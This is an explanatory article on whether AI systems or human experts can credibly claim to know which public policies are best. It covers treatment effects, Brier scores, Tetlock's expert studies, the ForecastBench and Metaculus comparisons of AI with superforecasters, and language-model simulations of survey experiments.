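# Can AI systems credibly claim to know which public policies are best?

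## What it means to know that a policy is best

Policy evaluation is the study of the effects of government action, such as whether a training scheme raises earnings or a tax on sugary drinks cuts sales. Economists and statisticians do most of it, and governments use their results, together with forecasts, to choose between options. Since the early 2020s people have also been able to ask such questions of large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. These systems learn patterns from very large collections of text, and they will recommend a policy and give reasons for it within seconds. Whether an answer from a language model or a minister's economic adviser amounts to knowledge depends on exactly what it asserts and on how often that source has been right about similar things.

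Someone who says that policy A is best makes five claims at once:

1. what policy A will do;
2. what each alternative would do, including leaving things as they are;
3. that these effects hold here, and at full scale;
4. that the reckoning leaves out no important effect, for instance one that arrives late, reaches people outside the programme or escapes measurement;
5. how much each effect matters.

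Claims 1 to 3 are empirical, so they are true or false regardless of what anyone wants, even if nobody can check them yet. Claim 5 depends on values. Claim 4 mixes the two, because whether a late effect exists is a question of fact, while how much it matters depends partly on what people care about. More evidence can narrow a dispute over what a policy will do. But it cannot by itself end a dispute between someone who cares most about total income and someone who cares most about the poorest tenth of the population, because they may agree on every predicted number and still want different policies.

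### Effects and counterfactuals

The *treatment effect* of a policy is the difference between an outcome with the policy and the same outcome without it. The *counterfactual* is what would have happened under the option not taken. Suppose a city sends nurses to visit patients who have just left hospital, and an all-knowing observer could list how often each of four patients would return to hospital over the next six months, with and without the visits.

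| Patient | Returns with visits | Returns without visits | Effect of the visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 3 | 4 | −1 |
| Ben | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Carl | 2 | 3 | −1 |
| Dora | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 1.5 | 2 | −0.5 |

The visits prevent half a return per patient on average. No real study can fill in the whole table, because Ana either gets the visits or does not. Nobody can observe both outcomes for the same person, so nobody can observe the effect on that person. Holland (1986) called this the fundamental problem of causal inference in *Statistics and Causal Inference*. He also stressed that an effect is always relative to some alternative. The −0.5 in the table is the effect of nurse visits relative to ordinary care. Compared with free taxis to the clinic, the same visits might have no effect or a harmful one.

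Suppose the city sends its nurses to the two sickest patients, Ana and Carl. An analyst would see an average of 2.5 returns among the visited patients and 0.5 among the others, and might conclude that visits put people in hospital. A *randomised trial* removes this bias by choosing the visited patients by lot. There are six ways to pick two patients out of four, and the difference between the two groups, averaged over all six, is exactly −0.5. Because sickness doesn't affect the draw, the visited patients' average returns match, on average across the draws, what all four patients would average with visits, and the unvisited patients' match what all four would average without them.

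Any single draw can still mislead. In this tiny example, the six possible results range from −3 to +2. Deaton and Cartwright (2018) emphasise in *Understanding and misunderstanding randomized controlled trials* that randomisation makes an estimate right on average over many hypothetical repetitions, but does not guarantee that any one estimate is close to the truth. Larger trials reduce the problem.

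A before-and-after comparison uses each patient's own past as the counterfactual, which assumes that nothing else would have changed. A programme in Camden, New Jersey, shows how badly this assumption can fail. The Camden Coalition, a local health-care organisation, sent nurses, social workers and community health workers to patients with very frequent hospital stays, and federal money paid for versions of the programme in other cities. In *Health Care Hotspotting*, Finkelstein, Zhou and colleagues (2020) randomly assigned 800 such patients to the programme or to usual care. Among the programme's patients, the probability of a hospital admission was 38 percentage points lower in the six months after enrolment than in the six months before, but admissions fell similarly in the control group. Within 180 days of discharge, 62.3% of the programme's patients were back in hospital, against 61.7%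 of the control group.

The explanation is regression to the mean. Staff enrolled people when their hospital use was at a peak, and many people's use falls after a peak with or without help. The result also depended on which earlier period was used for comparison. Compared with the period 12 to 18 months before enrolment, the same patients' probability of admission had risen by 29 points.

The trial does not rule out a modest benefit from the programme. After adjustment for differences between patients, the 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of effects compatible with the data, ran from a fall in readmissions of about 6 percentage points to a rise of nearly 8. Yang, Wiest and colleagues, some of them Coalition staff, later reanalysed the data in *Hospital Readmissions by Variation in Engagement in the Health Care Hotspotting Trial* (2023) and found lower readmission rates at 30 and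 90 days among patients who took part more. But patients' levels of participation were not randomly assigned, so the finding depends on how well the analysts allowed for differences between keen and reluctant patients.

### From one effect to "best"

The Camden trial compared one programme with usual care. To call the programme best, someone would also need to know the effects of other uses of the money, and studies of those uses often measure different outcomes. To compare effects on different outcomes, researchers convert them to *standard deviation (SD) units*. They divide the difference between the treated and control groups' average outcomes by the outcome's standard deviation, a measure of how widely it varies from person to person.

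*Interpreting Effect Sizes of Education Interventions* (Kraft, 2020) cites intensive tutoring, which raised mathematics achievement by 0.23 standard deviations (SD), and free school breakfasts for all, which raised it by 0.09 SD. An effect of 0.23 SD moves a student from the 50th percentile to the 59th, or from the 10th to the 15th. The psychologist Jacob Cohen's rule of thumb calls 0.2 SD small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large, so by that standard the effect of tutoring is small. Kraft objects that Cohen based these thresholds on a handful of small laboratory experiments, mostly with undergraduates. According to the Center for Global Development, a think tank, Kraft found a median effect of 0.10 SD in randomised trials of education programmes in high-income countries. Effects above 0.20 SD were in roughly the top third.

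The common scale can make results look more comparable than they are. A less reliable test has more random spread in its scores, so the same real gain equals fewer SDs. Effects are often two to four times as large on tests that researchers design around their own programme as on broad state tests. Comparing 0.23 with 0.09 also leaves out what tutoring and breakfast cost per child.

A policy's effect may also depend on place and scale. According to *The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments* (2016), neither trials nor observational studies can guarantee *external validity*, which means that an effect measured in one setting holds in another. Sometimes one of the steps between a policy and its intended effect fails. *Does this policy work here?* (Cartwright, Munro and Kelters, 2025) describes a tax on sugar-sweetened drinks in Barbados that was meant to cut sales by raising prices. Manufacturers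 found cheaper ways to make the drinks, so they did not need to raise prices as much.

Scaling up a policy can even reverse its effect. Deaton and Cartwright imagine a trial in which a new way of using fertiliser raises cocoa yields, and so the incomes of the farmers who try it. If all cocoa farmers adopt the method, the price of cocoa drops. Buyers do not buy much more cocoa when it gets cheaper, at least in the short run, so farmers' incomes fall, even though the trial result was correct for the farmers who took part.

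Studies can also miss effects because they end too soon or measure too little. In the 1960s and 1970s, American researchers ran experiments that guaranteed people a minimum income and taxed their earnings. Because the experiments were temporary, participants had a reason to take time off while the tax was high and make up the earnings later. A permanent scheme would not give them that reason. Benefits can also shrink over time. Kraft notes that Boston's high-performing charter schools had large effects on students' achievement while they attended, but only limited effects on whether they finished college. In Camden, the data could not show whether patients' relationships with their doctors improved.

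Even if an adviser knows what each policy would do, "what works is not equivalent to what should be," as Deaton and Cartwright put it. If one policy gives $500 to each of a thousand poor households and another gives $800 to each of a thousand middle-income households, the first is better only for someone who values a dollar to the poor more than 1.6 times as much as a dollar to the middle. Economists call such multipliers *welfare weights*, and no experiment can determine them.

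Experiments also leave out some facts that a person may need to judge a policy by their own values. Someone who is especially concerned about the people a policy harms will want to know how many there are. A trial gives the average effect but not, without further assumptions, the spread of individual effects. The average is zero if a policy does nothing to anyone, but also if it helps half the population and hurts the other half by the same amount.

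### Scoring forecasts

Until a government acts, the effects of its policy are forecasts, and some of the main tools for grading forecasts come from meteorology. *Calibration* is agreement between stated confidence and actual frequency: of all the things to which a calibrated forecaster gives a 70% chance, about 70% happen. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed a score for weather forecasts that now bears his name. In its usual form, the *Brier score* is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where an event that happens counts as 1 and one that does not counts as 0. A perfect forecaster scores 0, the worst possible forecaster scores 1, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. (Brier's own figures run from 0 to 2, because he added up the gaps for "rain" and "no rain".)

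If a forecaster gives each of ten policies a 70% chance of raising employment, each success adds (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09 to the total and each failure adds 0.7² = 0.49. If seven policies succeed, the score is (7 × 0.09 + 3 × 0.49) / 10 = 0.21. If only four succeed, it is (4 × 0.09 + 6 × 0.49) / 10 = 0.33, which is worse than the 0.25 for saying 50% every time. But ten forecasts is a small sample. Even if 70% was exactly the right probability for each policy and the outcomes were independent, four or fewer would succeed about one time in twenty.

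Brier was worried about forecasters who play the scoring system instead of stating what they think. His score gives them no reason to. If an event has probability *p* and the forecaster states *q*, the expected score is

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

The last term does not depend on *q*, so a forecaster does best by stating the probability she believes. The formula also shows that miscalibration accounts for (0.7 − 0.4)² = 0.09 of the bad score of 0.33. The remaining 0.24 is what a forecaster who said 40% for every policy would have scored.

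That second forecaster would have been perfectly calibrated without indicating which four policies would succeed. Education research offers a real base rate (the overall frequency of an outcome). Kraft (2023), in *The Effect-Size Benchmark That Matters Most*, found that 36% of effects on standardised achievement in randomised trials of education programmes were below 0.05 SD, so 64% reached that level. Unpublished failures probably make the true success rate lower. A forecaster who gives every programme a 64% chance of reaching 0.05 SD will be calibrated on trials like these, but she can't help an official choose between tutoring and breakfasts, since both get 64%.

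Over 100 such trials her Brier score would be 0.23. A colleague might give 60 of the programmes a 90% chance and the other 40 a 25% chance, and then see 54 of the first group and 10 of the second succeed. He would be just as well calibrated, but his score would be better, at 0.13, and the official could use his forecasts to choose between programmes. Brier made the same comparison with rain forecasts. It rained on three of his ten occasions, and the actual forecasts scored 0.19 on his scale, while a constant forecast of 30% would have scored 0.42.

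Policy questions are often about how much something will change as well as whether it will, and a forecaster can answer the "how much" with a range. *Interval coverage* is the share of outcomes that fall inside the stated ranges. If a forecaster gives twenty ranges with 90% confidence in each, about eighteen should contain the outcome. If only twelve do, coverage is 60% and the forecaster is overconfident. Good coverage, like good calibration, does not guarantee that a forecast is useful. A range from −1 to +1 SD would contain the effect of almost any education programme in a large field trial, but it would not help anyone choose between two programmes.

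### When a claim to know is credible

Anyone can check a rain forecast by seeing whether it rains, but nobody can directly observe a policy's effect, because that would require seeing what would have happened without the policy. A forecast of the effect therefore has to be checked against an estimate from a trial or some other *ex-post evaluation* (a measurement of the effects after someone has tried the policy), and the estimate has errors of its own. This makes good track records harder to build for forecasts of policy effects than for forecasts of events. Skill at forecasting events also may not carry over to policy effects, since predicting what will follow a policy is a different task from predicting what the policy will cause.

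A person or an AI system that claims to know which policy is best needs a record of scored predictions on similar questions. Success at predicting elections or share prices is weak evidence of skill at predicting the effects of policies. For an AI system, the results in that record must also be newer than its training data, because it may have recalled older results rather than predicted them. About 90% of past results should have fallen within the 90% ranges given for them, and those ranges should have been narrow enough to tell the options apart. The person or system must also publish the weight given to each outcome, so that a reader with different values can redo the calculation and see whether the same policy still comes out ahead.

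## Forecasts of political and economic events: experts, superforecasters and AI systems

Most scored forecasts concern events such as elections, wars and interest-rate decisions, because anyone can check the outcome later. The record goes back about four decades, and experts did poorly in its early years.

### Tetlock's experts

In the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock listened to renowned experts discuss Soviet intentions and American policy. Their confident predictions often contradicted one another, and the experts were unmoved by counterarguments, so he decided to measure the accuracy of experts' predictions. According to A Medley of Potpourri's *The Peculiar Blindness of Experts* (2019), 284 highly educated experts, who had worked in their specialities for more than 12 years on average, gave him 82,361 probability estimates over 20 years. *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014), a paper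 from Tetlock's research group, reports about 29,000 predictions. Most of the difference probably arises because a typical question called for three probabilities.

As Collins explains in *Expert Political Judgment*, participants rated three possible outcomes from 0 to 10, with the ratings adding up to 10. A question might ask whether a government would lose power, keep it or strengthen its position at the next election, or whether economic growth would be below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or above 3.25%. Tetlock then scored each person on calibration and on *discrimination*, the ability to give higher probabilities to things that happen than to things that don't. Someone who gives every outcome one chance in three has no discrimination.

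Tetlock's best-known comparison is with a "dart-throwing chimp", and the specialists were barely more accurate than that, as Harford recalls in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (2026). They were also less accurate than a rule that extended the recent past into the future. Statistical models that predict a quantity from its own past values and those of related quantities outperformed the specialists by a much wider margin. Collins, in *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment*, concludes that political observers who know how often each outcome usually occurs should predict the most common one.

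Some experts forecast better than others, and the difference lay in how they thought. The group Tetlock called foxes beat the group he called hedgehogs on both calibration and discrimination. Hedgehogs knew one big thing and applied it everywhere, while foxes knew many small things, distrusted grand ideas and combined information that sometimes conflicted. Foxes also changed their minds more readily, remembered their past mistakes better and could more easily see the case for the outcome they did not expect.

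The economist Bryan Caplan has argued that Tetlock judged the experts too harshly. Tetlock left out questions he thought too easy, so his experts got no credit for the many things any specialist knows, such as that Sweden will not invade Norway next year. He also chose three plausible outcomes for each question, so the random guesses he compared with the experts' forecasts already benefited from a good deal of expertise. Undergraduates who answered the same kind of question after reading a short briefing did much worse than the experts.

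Another defence is that the scoring was unfair to the experts. An analyst may overstate the danger of war on purpose, because missing a real war is worse than raising a false alarm. Or a prediction may narrowly fail, as when a coup collapses within hours. When Tetlock adjusted the scores for such arguments, the gap between foxes and hedgehogs narrowed but did not close. Caplan's point about hard questions is a good reply to the chimp comparison, but it does not explain why the experts did worse than simple rules applied to the same questions.

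### How tournaments found superforecasters

Tetlock's study showed that experts were poor forecasters on average, but it did not establish whether anyone could do much better. From 2011 to 2015 IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, ran a tournament to find out. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* describes five teams and a control group that gave probabilities for hundreds of geopolitical events, such as a deadly clash in the South China Sea. Most questions covered periods between a month and a year. The organisers chose questions for which a reasonable answer lay between 10% and 90%. They graded the forecasts with Brier's original score.

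The Good Judgment Project, which Tetlock ran with the psychologist Barbara Mellers, won. Each year it put roughly the most accurate 2% of its volunteers into teams and called them *superforecasters*. If they had merely been lucky, their accuracy would have fallen back towards the average the following year, the same regression to the mean that made the Camden hospital programme look successful. On the whole they stayed well ahead, which is good evidence of skill. However, this evidence covers only questions with clear answers that arrive within a year, and few of the effects that matter in policy fit that description.

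### ForecastBench and the claim of parity

The main contest between superforecasters and AI systems is ForecastBench, a project of the Forecasting Research Institute, whose president is Tetlock. Its questions are about events that have not happened yet, so a language model can't have read the answers in its training data. Each round has 500 questions. Half are *dataset questions*, which a computer writes by filling in templates from records of armed conflicts, economic statistics, share prices and Wikipedia. The other half are *market questions* from four platforms where people bet on events or post forecasts.

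Thirty-nine superforecasters answered ForecastBench questions once, in July 2024, and AI systems have been answering different questions ever since. To compare them, the institute adjusts each Brier score for the difficulty of the questions. For market questions it subtracts the Brier score that the market's own price earned on them. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, an analysis by a pseudonymous author, works through the superforecasters' result. On the 57 market questions that have since resolved, their median forecast had a Brier score of 0.0830 and the market had 0.1003, so their adjusted score is −0.0173. ForecastBench then adds back the average difficulty of all its market questions, which was 0.0769 in August 2026, and converts the sum to an index:

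100 × (1 − √0.0596) = 75.6.

A forecaster who always says 50% scores 50 on this index, and a perfect forecaster scores 100. The overall index gives equal weight to dataset and market questions. Harford reports that in October 2026 superforecasters scored 68.9, the best specialised AI systems 68.8 and ordinary people 62.8, while language models with no special tuning scored a little over 61. Even the best forecasters therefore scored closer to 50 than to 100.

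AI systems have quickly, and likely fully, caught up with superforecasters. In October 2025, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger reported in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that superforecasters were still ahead of the best model they had tested, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which had a Brier score of 0.101. That had changed by July 2026, when the Forecasting Research Institute published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The top system, from a company called Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, collects forecasts from several language models and has another model weigh their reasoning. On market questions alone, it was the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters.

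The institute tested whether each leading system's overall score differed from the superforecasters' by more than chance would explain. The p-value for Cassi AI was 0.41, so if the two were equally accurate, a gap at least this large in the same direction would appear about 41% of the time. The p-values were 0.16 and 0.15 for two entries from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. These results are consistent with equal accuracy but don't establish it, because a test with too few questions can fail to separate a good forecaster from a mediocre one. The institute says that the uncertainty ranges overlap substantially and fit parity better than an AI lead, and that its adjustment for difficulty becomes less reliable as the 2024 forecasts age. It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, and until those results are out, the comparison relies on human forecasts that are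 more than two years old.

Good Judgment, the company that grew out of Tetlock's project, sells superforecasters' predictions and would lose business if a machine matched them, but its reply, *Not So Fast*, makes some good points. The superforecasters of July 2024 worked largely alone and hardly updated their answers, although randomised comparisons in the original project had found that teams beat individuals. Some "market questions", such as whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup, also need little political judgement.

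The company's most serious charge is copying. Forecasters on ForecastBench see the market's price for each event, which serves as a probability: a contract that pays $1 if the event happens and sells for 36 cents implies a chance of about 36%. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it had seen. A system could look like a good forecaster by repeating what the crowd already believes. (The superforecasters saw prices too. One of them wrote that a price of 36% looked about right.)

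### Did anyone beat the market?

Dominus tested what forecasters added to those prices. Of 527 entries with enough resolved questions, 442 did significantly worse than the market, and none did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests. The correction matters because, with so many entries, some will do well by luck. If the roughly 90 entries that were not clearly worse than the market had all only matched it, about two would still have seemed to beat it at the usual significance threshold.

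Cassi AI's system and the superforecasters' median were the only two that did. Other people had singled out these two before Dominus did the analysis, so luck is a less plausible explanation than it would be for two arbitrary entries. Taken alone, their p-values were 0.004 and 0.017. It is fair to say that no AI system has reliably beaten the market on ForecastBench, though the best one may have done so.

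The comparison put entrants at a slight disadvantage. They saw a price from ten days before their forecasts were due, but ForecastBench scores them against the price on the due date, which is more accurate (a Brier score of 0.077 against 0.084). On the leaderboard, 69 of the 273 entries beat the older price, though this count doesn't allow for luck. Market prices are also a demanding standard. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions on four platforms, which found that the crowd's probabilities generally matched how often events happened, although they were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas.

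Dominus also found that ForecastBench's plain models did much worse without market prices. ForecastBench ran them twice on the same questions, once with the market price and once without it. With the price, their typical score on the index was 68.1, less than the 70.9 they would have got by copying the price. Without it, the typical score was 51.5, barely better than answering 50% every time. Specialised systems have search tools and would probably lose less, but ForecastBench has no such paired runs for them. The models' reliance on prices matters for policy because officials will rarely find a market price for questions such as how a new training scheme will affect earnings.

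Good Judgment prefers evidence from interest-rate forecasts. It cites a *Financial Times* test in which an AI system forecast US Federal Reserve decisions about as well as the market did but, by its own explanation, relied heavily on market-based trackers. The company says superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions. In September 2025, they put the chance of a rate cut at 100% while the market stayed in the low 90s, and the Fed cut rates. But this is a single question whose outcome was nearly certain anyway, and the two forecasts' Brier scores differ by less than 0.01.

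Good Judgment also scored its own forecasts for 16 US Senate races in November 2026. *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) reports scores of 0.086 for the company's superforecasters and 0.101 for Polymarket, a betting platform (lower is better). These scores assume that the Democrat won in Alaska, where votes were still being counted. If the Republican won, the scores would be 0.108 and 0.130. Sixteen races on one night are a small sample, and their results are not independent. Superforecasters gave the Democrats in Iowa, Ohio and Michigan a better chance than Polymarket did, and all three won, so one good guess about the national mood could account for much of the superforecasters' lead.

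### Contests with today's humans

Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs a contest that meets several of Good Judgment's objections. In each season of its FutureEval series, a team of ten professional forecasters ("Pros") answers some of the same questions as AI bots, at about the same time. According to Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*, the Pros get three days per question and can discuss it with one another, and the bots cannot see the Pros' forecasts. Metaculus picks the ten best bots by their scores on a separate set of questions and combines their answers.

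For a yes/no question, the bots' head-to-head score is 100 × ln(*b*/*p*), where *b* and *p* are the probabilities that the bots and the Pros gave to what happened. A score of zero means a tie.

| Season | Bots' average score against Pros | Significant lead for Pros? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | yes |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | no |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | yes |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 | yes |
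| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | no |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | no |

A score of −20 on a yes/no question means that the bots gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the Pros did. At −0.26, the shortfall is about 0.3%. The summer result has a p-value of 0.935 (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*), so it is very weak evidence of a lead for either side. The spring contest had only 99 shared questions, and its 95% interval ran from −4.9 to +2.4. Four of the ten Pros still beat every bot in the summer. But an outdated human baseline cannot explain the bots' large gains since mid-2025, because the humans were forecasting at the same time.

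The Metaculus Cup is a looser test, an open competition held several times a year with about fifty questions a season. Humans took the first two places in spring 2026, and a bot from the company Preseen came third. In July, forecasters on Metaculus put the chance of a bot winning the summer Cup at 15%, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. On 20 August a bot called laertes led with 661 points, and the best human had 621. Those standings come from *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026). De Neufville works with Preseen but calls such tournaments "more like exhibition results" than stringent head-to-head tests. The autumn Cup runs until 1 January 2027.

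Nobody knows how much further AI forecasting can improve. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan have predicted that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They think chance decides much of what happens, and that good human forecasters are already near the limit of possible accuracy. Results up to late 2026 fit that view, but they also fit steady improvement that is only now passing the human level. If Kapoor and Narayanan are right, a much more capable AI adviser would still be wrong about elections and wars roughly as often as a good human team.

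### Missed forecasts of AI progress

The best forecasters have done poorly at predicting progress in AI itself. In the summer of 2026, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem that year, according to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026). The Millennium Problems are seven famous questions in mathematics, each with a $1 million prize. In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven, with the company's AI, Claude (*An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, Understanding AI newsletter, 2026).

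A forecast of 5% for something that happens earns a Brier score of 0.90, where a shrug of 50% would have earned 0.25. One such miss proves little, since a calibrated forecaster's 5% events should happen one time in twenty. But Alexander says that top forecasters, human and AI, have underestimated the speed of AI progress every year, and errors that all point the same way are harder to blame on bad luck. (Some of the experts he spoke to do not think there is a problem.)

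Superforecasters also seem to have misjudged how soon AI would catch up with them. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports that, in a survey published in February 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat superforecasters' ForecastBench score by 2028. The median AI expert said 2030 and the median member of the public 2033. By July, several systems had roughly matched that score, though the survey had asked about beating it. In October 2025, Bastani and colleagues had given a better warning by extending a straight line through earlier scores, the same kind of rule that had outperformed Tetlock's experts. They projected parity around November 2026, with a range from December 2025 to January 2028.

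Part of the trouble may be a habit of favoring the status quo, which usually serves forecasters well. Metaculus tells its own bots to put extra weight on the status quo because the world mostly changes slowly. In spring 2026, two thirds of the contest's yes/no questions resolved "no", so the advice was sound for questions like those. But it is poor advice for anything that grows fast, and the same habit has hurt forecasts of other fast-growing series. It may also mislead someone judging a new policy, since new policies are usually meant to change the status quo.

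### Events and effects

De Neufville points out that decision makers often don't know what to do with the probability of a single outcome. They also need to know why the outcome is likely and what would make it more or less so. A forecaster can be excellent at estimating probabilities without having been tested on explaining them or identifying what would change them. For example, someone can correctly predict that the Federal Reserve will cut interest rates without predicting how the cut will affect unemployment.

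A forecaster who predicted that patients in the Camden programme would be less likely to enter hospital in the six months after they enrolled would have been right and earned an excellent Brier score. But admissions fell about as much in the control group, so the correct forecast was no guide to the programme's effect. Testing a forecaster's knowledge of the policy would have required asking, before anyone had seen the results, how much the two groups would differ.

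## Forecasts of trial results: how close researchers and AI systems come

Researchers can ask outsiders to predict a study's findings before the results are in. The Social Science Prediction Platform, a website led by the economists Stefano DellaVigna and Eva Vivalt, has collected such forecasts since 2020. Research teams describe their studies, and academics and other users predict the findings. The topics range from VAT exemptions on food in Papua New Guinea to the prices customers pay for laptop repairs.

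### How well people do

In *Forecasting Social Science*, DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025) analysed the platform's first 100 projects. More than 4,700 people had made 53,298 forecasts, and 66 of the projects had results to compare them with. Forecasters overestimated treatment effects on average, but the average forecast was still quite a good guide to the actual effect.

Suppose three programmes have true effects of 0.02, 0.06 and 0.10 SD, and forecasters expect 0.10, 0.14 and 0.18. Every forecast is 0.08 too high, but the order and the gaps between programmes are right. An official who had to pick one of the three would pick correctly. But if a programme needs an effect of at least 0.12 SD to be worth its cost, an official who relied on the forecasts would approve two programmes when none is good enough. Optimism like this does most harm when one of the options is to leave things as they are.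 It can also distort the ranking if people are more hopeful about new ideas than about familiar ones.

Academics were slightly more accurate than other forecasters, but expertise in the study's field did not help. More confident forecasters tended to be less accurate, which is unusual in forecasting research. In posts about the paper, Vivalt (2025) attributed this result to overconfident individuals, whom the platform can track across studies. On this evidence, ministers should not choose between economic advisers based on how confident they sound.

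Past accuracy is a better basis for choosing forecasters. People who forecast one study well tended to forecast others well too, and DellaVigna and Vivalt could identify a group of "superforecasters", much as Tetlock's team had done for geopolitical events. A paid panel that answered most of the surveys was also more accurate than the other users. Practice alone does not explain the panel's advantage, because repeat users outside the panel were no more accurate than the rest.

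### Two studies with forecasts beside the results

In a 2019 experiment, Cohn and colleagues handed "lost" wallets to strangers in many countries, randomly varied the amount of money inside and counted how many people returned them. *Predicting Social Science Results* (Evans, Imai and Toussaert, 2025) compares the results with economists' forecasts. The last two columns below are derived from that paper's figures.

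| Money in the wallet | Forecast return rate | Actual return rate | Forecast effect of the money | Actual effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69% | 39% | – | – |
| $13 | 69% | 57% | 0 points | +18 points |
| $94 | 66% | 66% | −3 points | +27 points |

The economists predicted the return rate for the $94 wallets exactly, but they greatly overestimated how many people would return an empty wallet. They therefore expected a large sum to make people slightly less likely to return a wallet, when it made them much more likely to.

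A trial of guaranteed income comes closer to a policy that governments might adopt. The research organisation OpenResearch ran it with university economists. Two non-profits gave $1,000 a month for three years to 1,000 low-income adults in Texas and Illinois, and $50 a month to a control group of 2,000. In *The causal effects of sustained unconditional cash transfers*, Bartik, Broockman and colleagues (2023) invited forecasts on the platform until March 2024 and paid forecasters according to their squared errors, which the Brier score also uses.

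The results came out that July. The current version of *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) reports that the money made recipients 4.1 percentage points less likely to work and cut their working time by one to two hours a week. Their income, excluding the transfers, fell by about $1,800 a year. Economists affiliated with the National Bureau of Economic Research, a leading American research network, had predicted the effects on employment and hours fairly accurately, but they expected a somewhat smaller fall in pay.

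The forecasters were too optimistic about recipients' hourly wages and their investment in education and skills. Hourly wages were 13 cents lower in the treatment group, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and Vivalt and colleagues could rule out a rise of more than 58 cents. The forecasters also overestimated how much recipients would cut back on looking for work.

Economists have studied for decades how extra income affects the amount people work, but have much less evidence about its effect on job quality. So these forecasters did best where they had the most evidence. That is reassuring about their employment forecasts, but the case for guaranteed income rests partly on the less-studied outcomes. Supporters have argued that a secure income would let people hold out for better jobs or retrain, and a forecaster who was right about hours but wrong about wages could still have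 ranked the policy too high.

### Simulated respondents

Researchers can get a forecast from a language model by having it simulate the participants. They describe a person to the model, perhaps by age, sex, education and politics, show it the message the treatment group will read, and ask it to answer the survey as that person would. They repeat this for many imagined people, with and without the message. The difference between the two average answers is the predicted treatment effect.

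A large test of this method, published in *Nature* in 2026, used 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans, with 469 effects and 119,330 real participants. Predictions from GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, correlated strongly with the actual effects and were about as accurate as pooled human forecasts. The correlation stayed high for studies that had not been published or posted by the model's knowledge cutoff, so memory of the studies does not explain the result.

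But the simulated effects were systematically too large. A high correlation does not rule this out, because correlation ignores scale. A model that doubled every effect would still correlate perfectly with the truth. The team also tried to predict 606 effects from 15 megastudies, which test many treatments at once. Correlations were lower there but comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts.

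Most survey experiments are also an easy case for this method, because participants read a text and answer questions about it soon afterwards, and a language model can be given the same text and questions. A training scheme is harder because it changes earnings over several years, through employers' hiring decisions, and a model can't be given that process as a questionnaire.

Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, argue that checking whether simulated answers look like real people's answers is the wrong test of a simulated experiment. Many people who use simulated respondents rely on this check because they have no real experiment to compare against. But if a simulation is off by *e*₁ in the treatment group and by *e*₀ in the control group, its error in the treatment effect is *e*₁ − *e*₀, which can be zero even when both errors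 are large. Suppose that real support for a policy is 60 without a message and 65 with it. A simulation that gives 70 and 75 is unrealistic but gets the 5-point effect right, while one that gives 62 and 62 is closer to the real levels of support but shows no effect.

Li and Ji measured how well three language models predicted individual answers and treatment effects in an experiment on 59,508 people in 62 countries. The experiment tested 11 ways of changing people's beliefs about climate change, their support for climate policies and their actions. On a scale from 0 to 100, the language models missed individual answers by 24 to 26 points on average, about the same as ordinary statistical models fitted to human data (23 to 24 points). But they missed the treatment effects by about 9 points, twice as much as the statistical models. Across countries, accuracy about individual answers was almost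 unrelated to accuracy about treatment effects (correlation of 0.10).

Choosing a method for its realism could make estimates of treatment effects less accurate. When Li and Ji showed the models examples of answers from similar people, the simulated answers became more realistic, but errors in the treatment effects grew in eight of nine comparisons. In the worst case, the average error in the effect on people's actions rose from 8 points to 44. The models also linked attitudes and behaviour too tightly. The correlation between belief in climate change and action was only 0.11 among real participants, but in one model's simulated data it was 0.39 with the basic prompt and 0.75 when the model was prompted to reason from values to beliefs to behaviour. Someone who relied on that model would expect a persuasive campaign to change what people do far more than it does.

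Li and Ji used small models that were already old by 2026 (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku), so little can be inferred about current systems from the size of their errors. But the arithmetic applies to any model and is easy to overlook. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Anticipate Behavioral Responses to Social Policies?*, trained a model to predict whether Chinese workers without regular employment would join a pension scheme, and which one. It scored 0.93 out of 1 on people it had not seen, and they propose it as a tool for simulating policy. But those people had made their choices under the existing rules, so the test did not show whether the model could predict how many more would join if the government lowered the minimum contribution, which a pensions minister would want to know.

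### Asking for the effect directly

The alternative is to describe the trial to a model and ask it to predict what the researchers will find. Chen, Hu and Lu did this for 276 field experiments from leading economics journals in *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (2025). For each of 1,261 conclusions, a GPT model had to choose among the true finding, its reverse and a statement that there was no relationship. It chose correctly 78% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random guessing.

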